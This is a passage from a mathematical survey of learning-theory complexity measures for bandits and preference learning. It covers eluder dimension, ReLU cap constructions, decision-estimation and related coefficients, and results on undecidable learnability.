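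If no score exceeds S in size, with S ≥ 4 and ε ≤ 1/8, Bakhtiari and colleagues obtain a dimension of at least

(d − 1)/(4b) · exp(b/4300), where b is the smaller of d − 1 and S rounded down.

At realistic ranges this bound is tiny. For d = 100 and S = 10 it is about 2.5, while even a linear class has dimension of order 100. The exponential factor reaches 2 only when b is nearly 3,000, and the whole bound doesn't exceed d until b is about 53,000. The constant 1/4300 is so small because the bound has to hold for every S ≥ 4. In the more general theorem behind it, the exponent approaches S/40 when both S and d are large. Even that version exceeds d only when S reaches about 290, which would mean odds of e^290 to 1, and no person's preferences could be that extreme.

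A variant of the construction gives much larger numbers when there are many features. The following calculation is a deduction, not a published result. Take unit vectors u₁, …, u_N in 4,095 dimensions whose pairwise inner products all lie between −1/8 and 1/8. Give answer i the 4,096 features (1, uᵢ), and compare it with a baseline answer whose features are all zero. Under the reference parameter B·(−1, 0), every answer except the baseline has reward −B. Under the parameter B·(−1, uᵢ), answer i has reward 0 and the other non-baseline answers have rewards between −1.125B and −0.875B. With B ≈ 8.89, all rewards lie between −10 and 0.

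The i-th function then differs from the reference by almost ½ at its own comparison and by at most 0.00028 at each of the others. Over 2.9 million comparisons, the squares of these small differences add up to less than 0.48². Choosing vectors at random, with entries that are positive or negative but all the same size, shows that 2.9 million suitable uᵢ exist. The preference class therefore has an eluder dimension of at least 2.9 million at scale 0.48, about 700 times the number of features. For rewards in a range of 5, and inner products of up to 1/10, the same method gives only about 6,500. So the exponential factor in the upper bound is not just an artefact of its proof, although the factor of 700 is far below 30 million.

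### The localised eluder dimension

A large eluder dimension need not mean high regret here, because comparisons on the flat part of the sigmoid have less noise as well as less signal. A comparison with win probability p has variance p(1 − p), which equals the sigmoid's slope at that point. Least squares treats all observations as equally noisy, so it gives too little weight to comparisons whose outcome is nearly certain.

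The algorithm of Bakhtiari and colleagues, ℓ-UCB, is still optimistic, but its confidence set contains every function whose total log loss on the past data is within β of the smallest. Their analysis then uses a localised eluder dimension, which counts only sequences at scales between ε and an upper limit s. For a GLM with the sigmoid link and s ≤ 1/(4κ), it is at most of order

d · log(1 + S²/(4ε)),

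with no factor that is exponential in S.

To prove this, we take a sequence at a scale ω no larger than s and let θₜ be the parameter for the t-th input. We move θₜ in a straight line towards the true parameter until the excess loss at the t-th input is exactly ω. The excess loss is convex along this line and zero at the true parameter, so the losses at the earlier inputs fall too. Each of these losses is now at most ω, so each score is within 2√(κω) ≤ 1 of its true value. When a score changes by at most 1, the slope of the sigmoid changes by at most a factor of e. We can therefore use the slopes at the true scores throughout, up to constants. The determinant argument for linear functions then applies, with each feature vector multiplied by the square root of its slope.

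Bakhtiari and colleagues bound the number of rounds with an excess loss above s separately. Suppose that a round costs 1 if the chosen answer loses its comparison and 0 if it wins, and let η* be the expected cost of the best answer. Over n rounds the regret is at most of order

√(n·η*·d·β) + d·β·S·e^S,

up to logarithms, with β of order S·d. The exponential factor no longer multiplies √n. Apart from the factor √S and logarithms, the first term matches a known lower bound for logistic bandits when η* is small.

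The second term is still so large that, for d = 10 and S = 10 with the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1, the bound falls below n only after about 3·10¹² rounds. Whether η* is small also depends on the opponent. Against a weak fixed baseline, the best answer might lose 1% of the time, which makes the first term ten times smaller than at η* = 1. If the learner compares two good answers instead, η* is close to ½ and the gain is small, but these comparisons fall on the steep part of the sigmoid.

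### ReLU caps after the link

Localisation deals with the flat part of the sigmoid, but not the flat part of a ReLU. We can see this by comparing the centre uᵢ of each cap with the zero input, where every cap function is 0. The zero reward function gives a win probability of ½ in every comparison. The function for uⱼ also gives exactly ½ when i ≠ j, because both rewards are 0. When i = j, the reward at the centre is ε, so the win probability is σ(ε), or about ½ + ε/4.

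The centres of the caps therefore form a star sequence for the preference class too, at a scale just below ε/4. This is a deduction from the cap construction, and it holds for every strictly increasing link if we replace ε/4 by the corresponding shift. At a small preference scale α, the length of the sequence is at least about

2·(R/(8√2·α))^((d−1)/2).

For d = 10, R = 1 and α = 0.01, this bound is about 36,000, compared with 18.6 million for rewards at the same numerical scale. The sigmoid divides the bound by 4^4.5 = 512, but it still grows exponentially in d. The longer sequence on nested spheres also works with the sigmoid, because its functions are zero at the zero input.

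The eluder dimension is still exponential in d when the reward range is narrow. All the win probabilities are then close to ½, where the sigmoid is almost linear and the link's curvature hardly matters. The localised dimension is also exponential in d. A cap function's excess loss is log cosh(ε/2), or about ε²/8, at its own centre and zero at the other centres. For any upper limit s, sufficiently low caps fall below it, and lower caps are more numerous. The proof for linear rewards does not carry over because it relies on scores being linear in the parameters.

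### Bilinear preferences

Functions that show up in only one comparison also occur in a model with no ReLU. In the generalized bilinear preference model, a person prefers a to b with probability

g(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)),

where g is the link and Θ is a d × d matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ and rank at most 2r. With r = 1, one can describe each answer by a point (x, y) in a plane, and the score of a against b is proportional to

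xₐ·y_b − yₐ·x_b.

If all the points lie on the line y = c, this equals c·(xₐ − x_b), a difference of rewards. *GL-LowPopArt* (2025) proves that, for r = 1, the preferences come from a reward function exactly when the points lie on a line. Three points spaced evenly around a circle give a cycle, in which each answer beats the next, as in rock-paper-scissors.

In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues bound the eluder dimension of this model from above by order d²·(L/μ)², up to a logarithm. For the linear link ½ + z they also prove a lower bound of

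d(d − 1)/2 · log₄(S/(√3·ε)),

where S limits the size of Θ. However, a matrix of rank 2r has only about 2dr free parameters. For d = 100 and r = 1 there are 197 parameters, while the lower bound is about 12,000 for S = ½ and ε = 0.01.

Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to "coordinate spikes", rank-2 matrices with 1 in position (i, j), −1 in position (j, i) and 0 everywhere else. If the answers have the coordinate vectors as their features, only a comparison of answer i with answer j can reveal the spike, so each of the d(d − 1)/2 pairs is independent of all the others. They conclude that methods based on the eluder dimension cannot efficiently exploit low rank. They derive their lower bound for the linear link, but the same pairs are independent under the sigmoid because a spike leaves every other win probability at ½.

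Allowing cycles therefore makes these bounds much larger. Linear Bradley–Terry rewards with d − 1 features are a special case with r = 1, in which the last of the d features is always 1. Moving from them to all matrices of rank 2 roughly doubles the number of parameters but raises the eluder dimension from order d to order d². The regret bound, which contains the square root of the product of the eluder dimension and the log covering number, rises from order d to order d^(3/2).

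A single hidden spike does little harm, however, because only one pair of answers is unequal and every other comparison is 50–50. A learner that picks an answer at random can be beaten more than half the time only if it picks the weaker answer of that pair, which happens with probability 1/d.

Lee and colleagues also analyse a method that explores for a fixed period, fits a low-rank matrix and then commits to the resulting policy. Under a measure of regret suited to games, the method's regret is at most of order r^(1/3)·C^(−4/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, where C measures how evenly the exploration covers the features. The dimension d appears explicitly only in the logarithm, but C is at most 1/d, so the bound still grows at least like d^(4/3).

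### A ReLU reward in a preference theorem

We can now put a ReLU class into the theorem of Chen and colleagues. Suppose that the learner knows the transition probabilities and that the total reward of a trajectory is a single ReLU neuron applied to d known features. Only the preference term of their regret bound remains,

√( d_pref(1/K) · K · log N_pref ),

where d_pref is the eluder dimension of the preference class and N_pref its covering number. The caps on a single sphere make d_pref(1/K) at least of order K^((d−1)/2), so the whole term is at least of order K^((d+1)/4). If d is 4 or more and K is large, this exceeds K, which is the most that the regret could possibly be.

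For d = 10, R = 1 and a million episodes, the dimension is at least 3.6·10²². Even without the covering number, the regret bound is then about 2·10¹⁴. Regret can't exceed one million here, so the theorem still holds for this class but its bound is uninformative.

For a ReLU class, Yang and colleagues' bound on the error rises with each additional question, because the dimension of the difference class at scale 1/K grows faster than K, the number of questions. For d = 10 and R = 1, the square root of the ratio of the dimension to K is at least 7.7 after ten questions and 430 after a hundred.

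In Yang and colleagues' experiments, though, ten questions per task were enough for useful results. On ten simulated robot-manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, their method reached an average normalised score of 65, compared with 57 for the next best method. Their theorem does not account for these results, because the reward models were neural networks and the only class for which they mention a finite eluder dimension is the generalised linear model.

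Much of the blow-up in the regret bound comes from the choice of scale. At the best scale, as in the bandit bound, a dimension of order ε^(−p) gives regret of order T^((p+1)/(p+2)) over T rounds. With the rate of Li and colleagues, p is d/2 and the best ε is of order T^(−2/(d+4)), so the regret is of order

T^((d+2)/(d+4)),

ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 10 the exponent is 6/7. Over a million rounds this gives a regret of about 139,000, or 14% of the maximum, instead of 2·10¹⁴. The coarser scale helps because the analysis no longer tries to detect caps that raise the win probability by less than ε. Missing such a cap costs at most about ε per round.

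The average loss still falls slowly. With ten features, it falls like T^(−1/7), so reaching one percentage point of win probability takes 10¹⁴ rounds. With a hundred features, reaching even ten percentage points takes 10⁵² rounds.

The nested spheres show that the eluder dimension grows at least as fast as ε^(−d/2), so for d = 10 the eluder method cannot improve on the exponent 6/7. The neuron has d + 1 parameters, so the covering argument bounds the dimension above by order ε^(−(d+1)). This guarantees an exponent of (d + 2)/(d + 3), or 12/13 for d = 10.

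A different algorithm could not do much better in the worst case. About ε^(−(d−1)/2) caps of height ε fit on the sphere without overlapping, up to constants. If the true reward is one of them, only comparisons that include an answer inside that cap are informative. Each shifts the win probability by at most about ε/4, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² of them to notice the cap. Searching a constant fraction of the caps therefore takes of order ε^(−(d+3)/2) comparisons, and the learner loses of order ε in most of them. Over T rounds, the worst-case regret is then at least of order

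T^((d+1)/(d+3)).

For d = 10, this exponent is 11/13, or 0.846, just below the 0.857 from the eluder calculation. With exact rewards, the corresponding lower bound has exponent 7/9, or 0.778, because one observation inside the cap reveals it.

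## Whether decision-estimation and generalized eluder coefficients stay small

A ReLU neuron and the same neuron turned upside down both have an exponential eluder dimension, but only the first is hard to learn. A better measure would be exponential for the ReLU neuron and polynomial for the upside-down one, so these two classes are a good test of the newer measures that have been proposed. All of them are exponential for the ReLU neuron, as they must be to give correct regret bounds. For the upside-down neuron, the result depends on whether a measure counts all of a function's errors or only its overestimates.

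### The DEC as a game

The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) is the value of a game between a learner and an opponent. The learner has a guess g for the reward function and picks a probability distribution p over actions. The opponent then picks the true function f from the class F. For a bandit with Gaussian noise of fixed size, the value is, up to constants,

dec_γ(F, g) = min_p max_{f in F} E_{a∼p} [ f(a_f) − f(a) − γ·(f(a) − g(a))² ],

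where a_f is the best action under f. The first two terms are the learner's regret. The last is the information it gains, measured by how far the true reward is from the guess at the chosen action. A larger γ gives more weight to information. The DEC of the class is the value for the worst guess in it.

The general definition in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* replaces the squared difference with the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the whole distributions of the observations under f and g. This matters when the noise is informative. Suppose the reward of the best of A arms encodes the arm's number in its low-order digits. One pull of that arm then identifies it, so regret is of order A however long the learner plays. The encoding barely changes the mean reward, so the squared difference would not capture this information.

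For an ordinary bandit with A arms, we can work out the DEC almost exactly. Let the guess be that all arms have the same reward, and let the opponent raise one arm, chosen at random, by Δ. Whatever distribution the learner picks, it plays the raised arm with probability 1/A on average. The value is therefore at least

Δ·(1 − 1/A) − γΔ²/A,

and the best choice of Δ makes this (A − 1)²/(4Aγ). Thompson sampling guarantees that the value is at most A/(4γ). With ten arms and γ = 1,000, the DEC lies between 0.0020 and 0.0025. If each pull revealed the rewards of all the arms, it would be of order 1/γ for any number of arms.

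### Upper and lower bounds on regret

The upper bound comes from an algorithm called Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D). In each round E2D estimates the reward function from past data, solves the game with this estimate as the guess, and draws an action from the resulting distribution. By the definition of the game, the expected regret of the round is at most dec_γ plus γ times the expected squared error of the estimate at the chosen action. Over T rounds this gives

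Regret(T) ≤ T·dec_γ + γ·Est,

where Est is the total squared error. For a finite class, a standard forecasting method keeps Est at order log |F|. The estimates can be averages of functions in F, in which case the DEC must allow such averages as guesses.

In the other direction, every algorithm has regret of at least order

max_γ min{ T·dec_γ, γ }

on some problem in the class, up to logarithms. The opponent in this version may only use functions whose best reward is not much higher than that of the guess.

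The two bounds differ mainly by the estimation term. For A arms, the true rate is the lower bound, √(AT). A refined upper bound, which replaces log |F| with the log of the number of possible best actions, gives √(AT log A). For linear rewards with d features on the unit ball, the true rate is instead the upper bound, d√T, and the lower bound is only √(dT). The DEC alone therefore doesn't determine the exact rate, and Foster, Kakade and colleagues expect a full answer to need further complexity parameters. Follow-up work removed two smaller gaps, concerning the restriction on the opponent and the use of averages as guesses.

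### Bounding the DEC by the star number

Thompson sampling also gives a bound on the DEC in terms of the star number. The version below is deduced from the definitions and assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and finitely many actions.

By a minimax theorem, we may assume that the opponent draws f from a distribution known to the learner, who uses it for Thompson sampling. We draw n functions f₁, …, fₙ independently from this distribution, with best actions a₁, …, aₙ. We keep the index i if fᵢ overestimates g at aᵢ by more than Δ, while its squared differences from g at the other n − 1 actions add up to at most Δ². The kept actions form a star sequence, so there are at most as many of them as the star number s(Δ). We therefore keep each index with probability at most s(Δ)/n.

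Suppose that the expected squared difference between f and g, at the actions the learner plays, is at most Δ²/(2n). By Markov's inequality, a function that has this property and overestimates g by more than Δ is kept at least half the time. Such functions therefore have total probability at most 2s(Δ)/n. All other large overestimates give the learner enough information to pay for themselves. Choosing n separately for overestimates between Δ and 2Δ, between 2Δ and 4Δ, and so on, we get

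dec_γ(F) ≤ Δ + 64·s(Δ)·⌈log₂(1/Δ)⌉/γ + 1/(2γ) for every Δ ≥ 8/γ.

The last term covers the errors the guess makes at the learner's actions. The star number never exceeds the eluder dimension, so the same inequality holds with the eluder dimension in place of s(Δ). But the eluder dimension can be much larger. Step functions on a million points have an eluder dimension of a million and a star number of 2, so their DEC is of order 1/γ up to logarithms.

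### Measuring errors at greedy actions

The generalized eluder coefficient (GEC) keeps the idea of comparing new errors with past ones, but it tests each function only on the policy that the function itself recommends. Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *GEC*, define it for problems with H steps per episode. For a bandit we set H = 1 and use squared errors. The GEC is then the smallest number G such that, for every sequence f₁, …, f_T in F with best actions a₁, …, a_T,

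Σₜ [fₜ(aₜ) − f*(aₜ)] ≤ √( G · Σₜ Σ_{s<t} (fₜ(a_s) − f*(a_s))² ) + 2√(G·T) + ωT.

The left side adds up how much each function overestimates the reward of its own best action. The double sum adds up each function's errors on the earlier actions. The last two terms allow for a start-up period and a small tolerance ω.

In an optimistic algorithm, the function fₜ predicts a best reward at least as high as the true one, so the left side of this inequality bounds the regret. If each fₜ has a total squared error of at most β on the past actions, the regret is of order √(G·T·β). Zhong and colleagues also give a posterior-sampling algorithm with regret of order √(G·H·T·log |F|) for a finite class. It samples functions from a posterior whose prior gives more weight to those with high predicted values, so it doesn't have to solve a game in every round as E2D does.

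Unlike the eluder dimension, the GEC includes in its sequence only actions that are best under some function in the class, so the functions can be arbitrarily complicated on all other actions. In longer problems, it also allows the errors to be Bellman residuals or errors in predicted observations, averaged over the trajectories that a policy produces. Simple structure in the dynamics can then keep the GEC small. Zhong and colleagues prove this for problems of low Bellman eluder dimension, for several low-rank models, and for many problems in which the learner sees only part of the state.

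### Replacing points by distributions

The sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC) replaces single actions with distributions over actions. We can define it through coverage, which measures how well data from p predict the average reward under another distribution λ:

C_ω(p, λ) = sup_{g, g′ in F} (E_λ[g − g′])² / ( ω + E_p[(g − g′)²] ).

Coverage is large if two functions nearly agree on the data but disagree under λ. The version of the SEC in Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, is

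SEC_ω = sup Σᵢ C_{Nω}(λ₁ + … + λᵢ, λᵢ), i = 1, …, N,

where the supremum is over all N and all sequences λ₁, …, λ_N from a chosen set of distributions. An earlier version adds a constant of 1 to the denominator instead of Nω and leaves λᵢ out of the data.

Working with distributions helps if the learner competes against a benchmark that may put at most 1/h times as much probability on any action as a fixed base distribution does. The SEC then has an upper bound of (1/h)·log(1 + 1/ω) for every reward class, including neural networks, and Qin and Zhang obtain regret of order √(T·log |F|/h) up to logarithms. This benchmark is easier to match because it can't concentrate on a tiny region. For example, the caps of height 0.01 for a neuron with ten inputs each cover at most one part in 18.6 million of the sphere. With h = 0.01 and a uniform base distribution, the benchmark earns less than 10⁻⁷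 per round, even if it is chosen with knowledge of the cap's location. Coverage by a reference policy, which matters for language models, relies on a similar restriction.

If the set contains only single actions, however, the SEC is nearly the same as the eluder dimension. An eluder sequence of length E at scale α makes every term in the sum at least 1/3 when ω ≤ α²/E, so the SEC is at least E/3. Conversely, sorting the inputs into bins as in the proof of the general regret bound shows that the SEC is at most of order

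E(√ω)·log²(1/ω).

Both inequalities are deductions from the definitions, with E the original eluder dimension based on pairs.

### The link to offline regression

Qin and Zhang use the SEC to design contextual bandit algorithms that rely on offline regression, which fits a function to a fixed batch of data. They introduce the decision-offline estimation coefficient (DOEC),

doec_{γ,ω} = min_p max_λ ( E_λ[ĝ] − E_p[ĝ] + C_ω(p, λ)/γ ),

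for the worst estimate ĝ in the class. The learner must choose a distribution p that looks nearly optimal under ĝ and also covers every alternative λ. Unlike the DEC, the DOEC doesn't refer to the error of the estimate, so a method that only analyses completed batches of data is enough.

Their two main inequalities are

doec_{γ,ω} ≤ 10·SEC_ω/γ and dec_γ ≤ doec_{γ,ω} + 1/γ + γω.

The proof of the first inequality gives an algorithm that builds the distribution p step by step. With ω = 1/γ², the two inequalities bound the DEC by the SEC, and hence by the eluder dimension, up to logarithms.

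For contextual problems, the functions in these formulas are the rewards in a single context. Qin and Zhang show that the DOEC is small if the eluder dimension is bounded in each context, which is a much weaker condition than a bound over all pairs of contexts and actions. In the earlier example with caps in the space of contexts and only two actions, the eluder dimension is at least 18.6 million over pairs but at most 2 in any one context. The weaker condition is enough because the contexts come from a fixed distribution, and offline regression predicts well on average over that distribution.

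The first inequality can be very loose. In a problem with a k-bit cheating code, Qin and Zhang show that the SEC is at least the smaller of 2^(k−2) and 1/(2ω), while the DOEC is at most of order √(k/γ) + k/γ. For k = 20, the SEC can exceed 260,000. The SEC covers the worst order of actions, while under the DOEC the learner can choose the special actions that reveal the code. With this bound on the DOEC, their algorithm has regret of order (k·log |F|)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

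### The dissimilarity dimension and the bias of a neuron

Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation*, define a measure that depends on how highly each function rates its own action. Fix a target reward α and a gap ε. The dissimilarity dimension is the largest D for which there are pairs (f₁, a₁), …, (f_D, a_D) and a number c ≤ α − ε with

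fᵢ(aᵢ) ≥ α for every i, and |fⱼ(aᵢ) − c| ≤ ε/√D whenever i < j.

Each function predicts a good reward for its own action and nearly the same mediocre reward c for all earlier actions. Least-squares algorithms that always play an action whose predicted reward is at least α have regret of at most order D^1.25·√(β·T), where D is the dimension at gap 1/T or more and β bounds the squared error on past actions. Optimism ensures that they play such actions when the best reward is unknown.

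The dissimilarity dimension at gap 3ε/2 is at most nine times the eluder dimension at scale ε, and it can be far smaller. Brukhim and colleagues construct classes on the circle whose functions are linear near their best actions but take arbitrary values of ±ε at N points elsewhere. These classes have eluder dimension at least N and dissimilarity dimension at most 16.

For linear rewards in n dimensions, the stated upper bound is 4n + 3, with no dependence on ε. The proof assumes that fⱼ(aᵢ) is close to c for i > j as well, which the definition doesn't require. A one-dimensional counterexample uses the actions 3⁻⁷, 3⁻⁶, …, 1 with the parameters 1, 3⁻¹, …, 3⁻⁷, where α = ε = 3⁻⁷ and c = 0. These eight pairs satisfy the definition, but the stated bound is 7. The comparison with the eluder dimension still gives a bound of order n·log(1/ε).

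Brukhim and colleagues also study the neurons relu(⟨θ, a⟩ − b) with a fixed b, where θ and a lie in the n-dimensional unit ball. They set the target α to the best possible reward, 1 − b. For every b up to 1 − ε, they prove an upper bound of order ε^(−n/2). At b = 1 − ε, where the neuron is positive only on a cap of height ε, their proof gives a lower bound of the same order. That proof makes the same error as the earlier packing arguments, and the correct exponent in the lower bound is (n − 1)/2.

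The bound for all b hides a large change as b varies. A neuron can reach the target only if θ is a unit vector and a = θ. Unit vectors with inner products of at most b therefore satisfy the definition with c = 0, and the cap count shows that there are at least

2·(1 − b²)^(−(n−1)/2)

of them. For n = 100, this is about 3 million at b = ½ and 10³⁶ at b = 0.9.

At b = 0, the dimension is polynomial in n. If c exceeds ε/√D, all the inner products are positive, and the linear bound for symmetric cases gives D ≤ 2n + 1. Otherwise every inner product z between different vectors is at most η = 2ε/√D, so (z + 1)(z − η) ≤ 0. We sum this expression over all ordered pairs of vectors, including each vector with itself. The inner products have a nonnegative sum, and their mean square is at least 1/n, so

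D²·(1/n − η) ≤ 2D·(1 − η).

D is therefore at most the larger of 4n and 16ε²n², which is 400 for n = 100 and ε = 0.05. The calculation for b = 0 is a deduction. The eluder dimension of the same neurons is still exponential in n.

### All the measures on the hidden caps

Let d be the number of inputs and ε the height of the hidden caps in reward. We saw that we can choose N cap centres so that each cap function is zero at all the other centres, where N is at least 18.6 million for d = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.01.

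For the GEC, let f* be one of the cap functions and let f₁, f₂, … run through the others. Each fₜ overestimates the reward at its own centre by ε and makes no error at the earlier centres, so the double sum is zero. The definition then requires (N − 1)·ε to be at most 2√(G·(N − 1)) + ω·(N − 1), which means

G ≥ (N − 1)·(ε − ω)²/4.

When ω is negligible, this is about 465 for ten inputs and 26 billion for twenty. These values are smaller than N because the GEC weights each error by its square, but they still grow exponentially in d.

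For the DEC, let the guess be zero and let the opponent place a cap at random. Any action lies in the cap with probability at most s, the fraction of the sphere that the cap covers. The value of the game is therefore at least

ε·(1 − s) − γ·s·ε².

This is the same calculation as for a bandit with 1/s arms. With ten inputs and ε = 0.01, the DEC is still about 0.005 at γ = 930 million, while a ten-armed bandit's DEC at the same γ is below 3·10⁻⁹. Choosing the best ε for each γ shows that the DEC falls no faster than γ^(−2/(d+1)), up to constants that depend on d. Setting T·dec_γ equal to γ gives regret of order T^((d+1)/(d+3)), which has the same exponent as the direct minimax bound for noisy comparisons. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* also lists a lower bound of 2^d for ReLU bandits.

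The same paper proves, under mild conditions, that regret of order T^p with p < 1 is achievable exactly when the DEC decreases at least as fast as some power of 1/γ. The hidden caps meet this criterion for every fixed d. For d = 100, though, the power is about 0.02, so a class that is learnable in this sense can still be impractical to learn.

The other measures are exponential too. The cap centres satisfy the definition of the dissimilarity dimension with α = ε and c = 0, so the dimension is at least N. Each centre contributes at least ½ to the SEC once ω is below ε²/N, so the total is at least N/2. The DOEC must be exponential because it is an upper bound on the DEC.

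### Only overestimates matter for the upside-down neuron

The upside-down neuron, f(a) = 1 − relu(⟨a, θ⟩) on the same slice of the unit ball, has concave rewards, so Foster and Rakhlin's polynomial bound on the DEC applies. It still has a long eluder sequence, but the functions in that sequence all underestimate the reward relative to the constant 1, and an optimistic learner has no reason to act on an underestimate.

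If we count only overestimates, the upside-down neuron behaves like a linear class. Take an eluder sequence with reference f* in which every fₜ overestimates f* by more than ε at its own action aₜ. No reward exceeds 1, so f*(aₜ) is below 1 − ε and the true neuron is active at aₜ, with an output above ε. A later function agrees with f* to within ε at this action. Its neuron must therefore be active there as well, since otherwise the two rewards would differ by more than ε. With both neurons active, the difference in reward is linear in the parameters:

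fₜ(a_s) − f*(a_s) = ⟨a_s, θ* − θₜ⟩ for s < t.

The inner product ⟨aₜ, θ* − θₜ⟩ is at least as large as the overestimate at aₜ, because relu(z) ≥ z. The sequence is therefore also an eluder sequence for linear functions, so its length is at most of order d·log(1/ε).

This has consequences for three of the measures, all of them deductions:

- The GEC adds up signed errors, so underestimates can only reduce the left side. The binning argument, applied to overestimates of similar size, shows that the GEC is of order d up to logarithms.
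- The star-number argument for the DEC used only overestimates. For guesses in the class, the DEC is therefore of order d/γ up to logarithms, which improves on the d⁴/γ from concave bandits.
- In the dissimilarity dimension, every function must give the earlier actions a reward near c, which is below 1. All the relevant neurons are then active, and the dimension is at most of order d·log(1/ε).

The bound on the GEC also shows that unmodified UCB has regret of order d√T, up to logarithms, for this class when rewards are noisy and β is of order d. The earlier argument covered only noise-free rewards.

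The SEC depends on squared differences between functions, so turning every function upside down leaves it unchanged and exponential. The DOEC is also exponential. If the estimate ĝ is the constant 1, all actions look equally good and only the coverage term remains. For any distribution p, some cap has probability at most s under p, and the coverage of its centre is at least 1/(s + ω/ε²). For d = 11, ε = 0.01 and very small ω, the DOEC is at least about 3.9 million divided by γ. An offline method that guarantees good coverage would have to search for every cap, including those that contain only bad actions.

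| Measure | Hidden caps | Upside-down neuron | Basis for the upside-down neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eluder dimension, star number | Exponential | Exponential | Cap construction |
| SEC (single actions) | Exponential | Exponential | Deduced: unchanged by a change of sign |
| DOEC, times γ | Exponential | Exponential | Deduced from the coverage term |
| DEC, times γ | Exponential | Polynomial; order d for guesses in the class | Published; order d deduced |
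| GEC | Exponential | Order d | Deduced |
| Dissimilarity dimension | Exponential | Order d | Deduced |

(The last three entries for the upside-down neuron leave out logarithms.)

The case of several upside-down neurons is less clear. If the reward is a constant minus a sum of ReLU neurons, it is still concave, so the polynomial bound on the DEC from concave bandits still applies. The argument about overestimates no longer applies, because a candidate function can switch off one neuron and compensate with another. None of these papers gives the GEC or the dissimilarity dimension of such networks.

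## Whether any single dimension can decide what is learnable

In classification, a single number, the VC dimension, determines whether a class of two-valued functions is learnable. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions produce every possible pattern of values. If it is finite, a learner can find a nearly optimal classifier from a number of random examples roughly proportional to it, but if it is infinite, no fixed number of examples is enough. Theorists have looked for a bandit counterpart for more than a decade, and the eluder dimension was an early candidate.

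Here, a reward class is learnable if, for every ε, some algorithm reliably finds an action within ε of the best, within a number of observations that is the same for every reward function in the class. *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable* (Hanneke and Yang, 2023) proves that, for noise-free rewards, a class is learnable exactly when some algorithm has sublinear regret on it.

### Finite character

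You can prove that a class has VC dimension at least d by listing d inputs and 2^d functions from the class that together give every possible labeling of those inputs. Anyone can check the proof from the values of those functions at those inputs, however large the class is. A dimension has finite character if any true lower bound on it can be proved this way, with finitely many inputs and functions.

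The eluder dimension has this property. An eluder sequence of length d consists of d inputs, d functions and a reference function, and the definition depends only on the functions' values at those inputs. The original definition uses up to 2d functions instead of d functions and a reference function. Star sequences and threshold sequences are also finite lists.

*On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) proves that no dimension with finite character characterises bandit learnability. To do so, a large dimension would have to imply that every algorithm needs many queries, and a small one that some algorithm needs few. Suppose a class has dimension at least d. By finite character, some finite list shows this. The proof picks an action x₀ that is not on the list and changes its reward under each function to encode that function's originally best action. The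 list is still valid, so the dimension is still at least d. But without noise, the learner now needs at most two queries. It queries x₀, then the action encoded in the reward, and chooses whichever has the higher reward.

For example, suppose we number the centres of a ReLU neuron's N hidden caps and add one action whose reward is 0.005·i/N when the i-th cap is the true reward. For ten inputs and ε = 0.01, N is at least 18.6 million. The eluder dimension is still at least N, but querying the added action once reveals the best action. This is a version of Foster and Rakhlin's "cheating code" that encodes the best action's index in a single reward.

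A code like this is very sensitive to noise. Neighbouring values differ by less than 3·10⁻¹⁰, so with noise of size 1 it takes about 10¹⁹ observations to read the number exactly, while testing every cap centre takes only about 2·10¹¹. Brukhim and colleagues also construct a class with infinitely many actions that is learnable with one query when there is no noise, but is not learnable with any amount of Gaussian noise.

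In a finite version with K ordinary actions and noise of size 1, even a partial reading of the code narrows the search. After n observations of the code, about K/√n candidates remain, and testing them takes about K/√n more observations. The total is smallest when n is about K^(2/3), and is then also of order K^(2/3). Brukhim and colleagues show that this order is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. For a million actions, it is about 10,000 observations instead of a million.

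Even when noise spoils the code, no dimension with finite character can decide what is learnable, because a simpler change works with any noise (this version is deduced from their argument). If x₀ has the maximum reward of 1 under every function, the learner can play it in every round and have no regret, yet the finite list is unaffected. Adding inputs never makes a class easier to learn in classification, but one additional action can make a bandit problem trivial, and a finite list can't rule out such an action elsewhere.

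The theorem therefore shows that the eluder dimension, which gives an upper bound on difficulty, cannot also give a matching lower bound. The same is true of any successor of the same type.

A class that can be learned with few queries may still require a lot of computation. Brukhim and colleagues construct a class in which one action encodes a logical formula. If the formula can be satisfied, the action corresponding to its smallest satisfying assignment encodes the best action. Two queries are enough to identify the best action, but no algorithm can do this in polynomial time unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. This is true even though fitting a function to past rewards and maximising a known function are both easy for this class.

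### A class that set theory leaves undecided

Hanneke and Yang had already found a more extreme obstacle, a class of noise-free reward functions on the real numbers whose learnability is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The class is learnable under one set of additional axioms and unlearnable under another.

In the EMX ("estimating the maximum") problem, a learner sees random samples from an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 and must name a finite set of points that has nearly the highest possible probability. *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (Taylor, 2019) explains the result of Ben-David and colleagues that ZFC can neither prove nor disprove that this is possible. The answer depends on the size of the set of real numbers.

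Hanneke and Yang translate the EMX problem into a bandit problem. Every finite set h becomes an action with reward (2 + P(h))/3, so a good action is a set with high probability. The remaining actions have rewards of at most 1/3. If the learner picks among them at random, their rewards act as samples from P. A method for the EMX problem therefore also solves the bandit problem. The converse is harder to prove, because a bandit learner can also query the actions that stand for sets. Hanneke and Yang show that these queries help only if the learner can guess sample points it hasn't seen, and that a learner that can do this can also solve the EMX problem.

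For their impossibility result, Hanneke and Yang give one exotic class whose learnability the axioms of set theory don't settle. The impossibility theorem of Brukhim and colleagues needs no special axioms and applies even to finite classes, whose learnability is never in doubt. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) lists several other learning problems with the same kind of independence and asks whether limiting the size of the domain would restore a characterisation. For bandits, such a limit does not restore a dimension of finite character.

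Set-theoretic obstacles to learnability do not arise for neural rewards with bounded weights and inputs. These rewards change by a limited amount per unit of distance, so a fine enough grid of actions contains a nearly optimal one for every function in the class. A learner can try every action on the grid, so the only question is how many observations it needs.

### The fractional covering number

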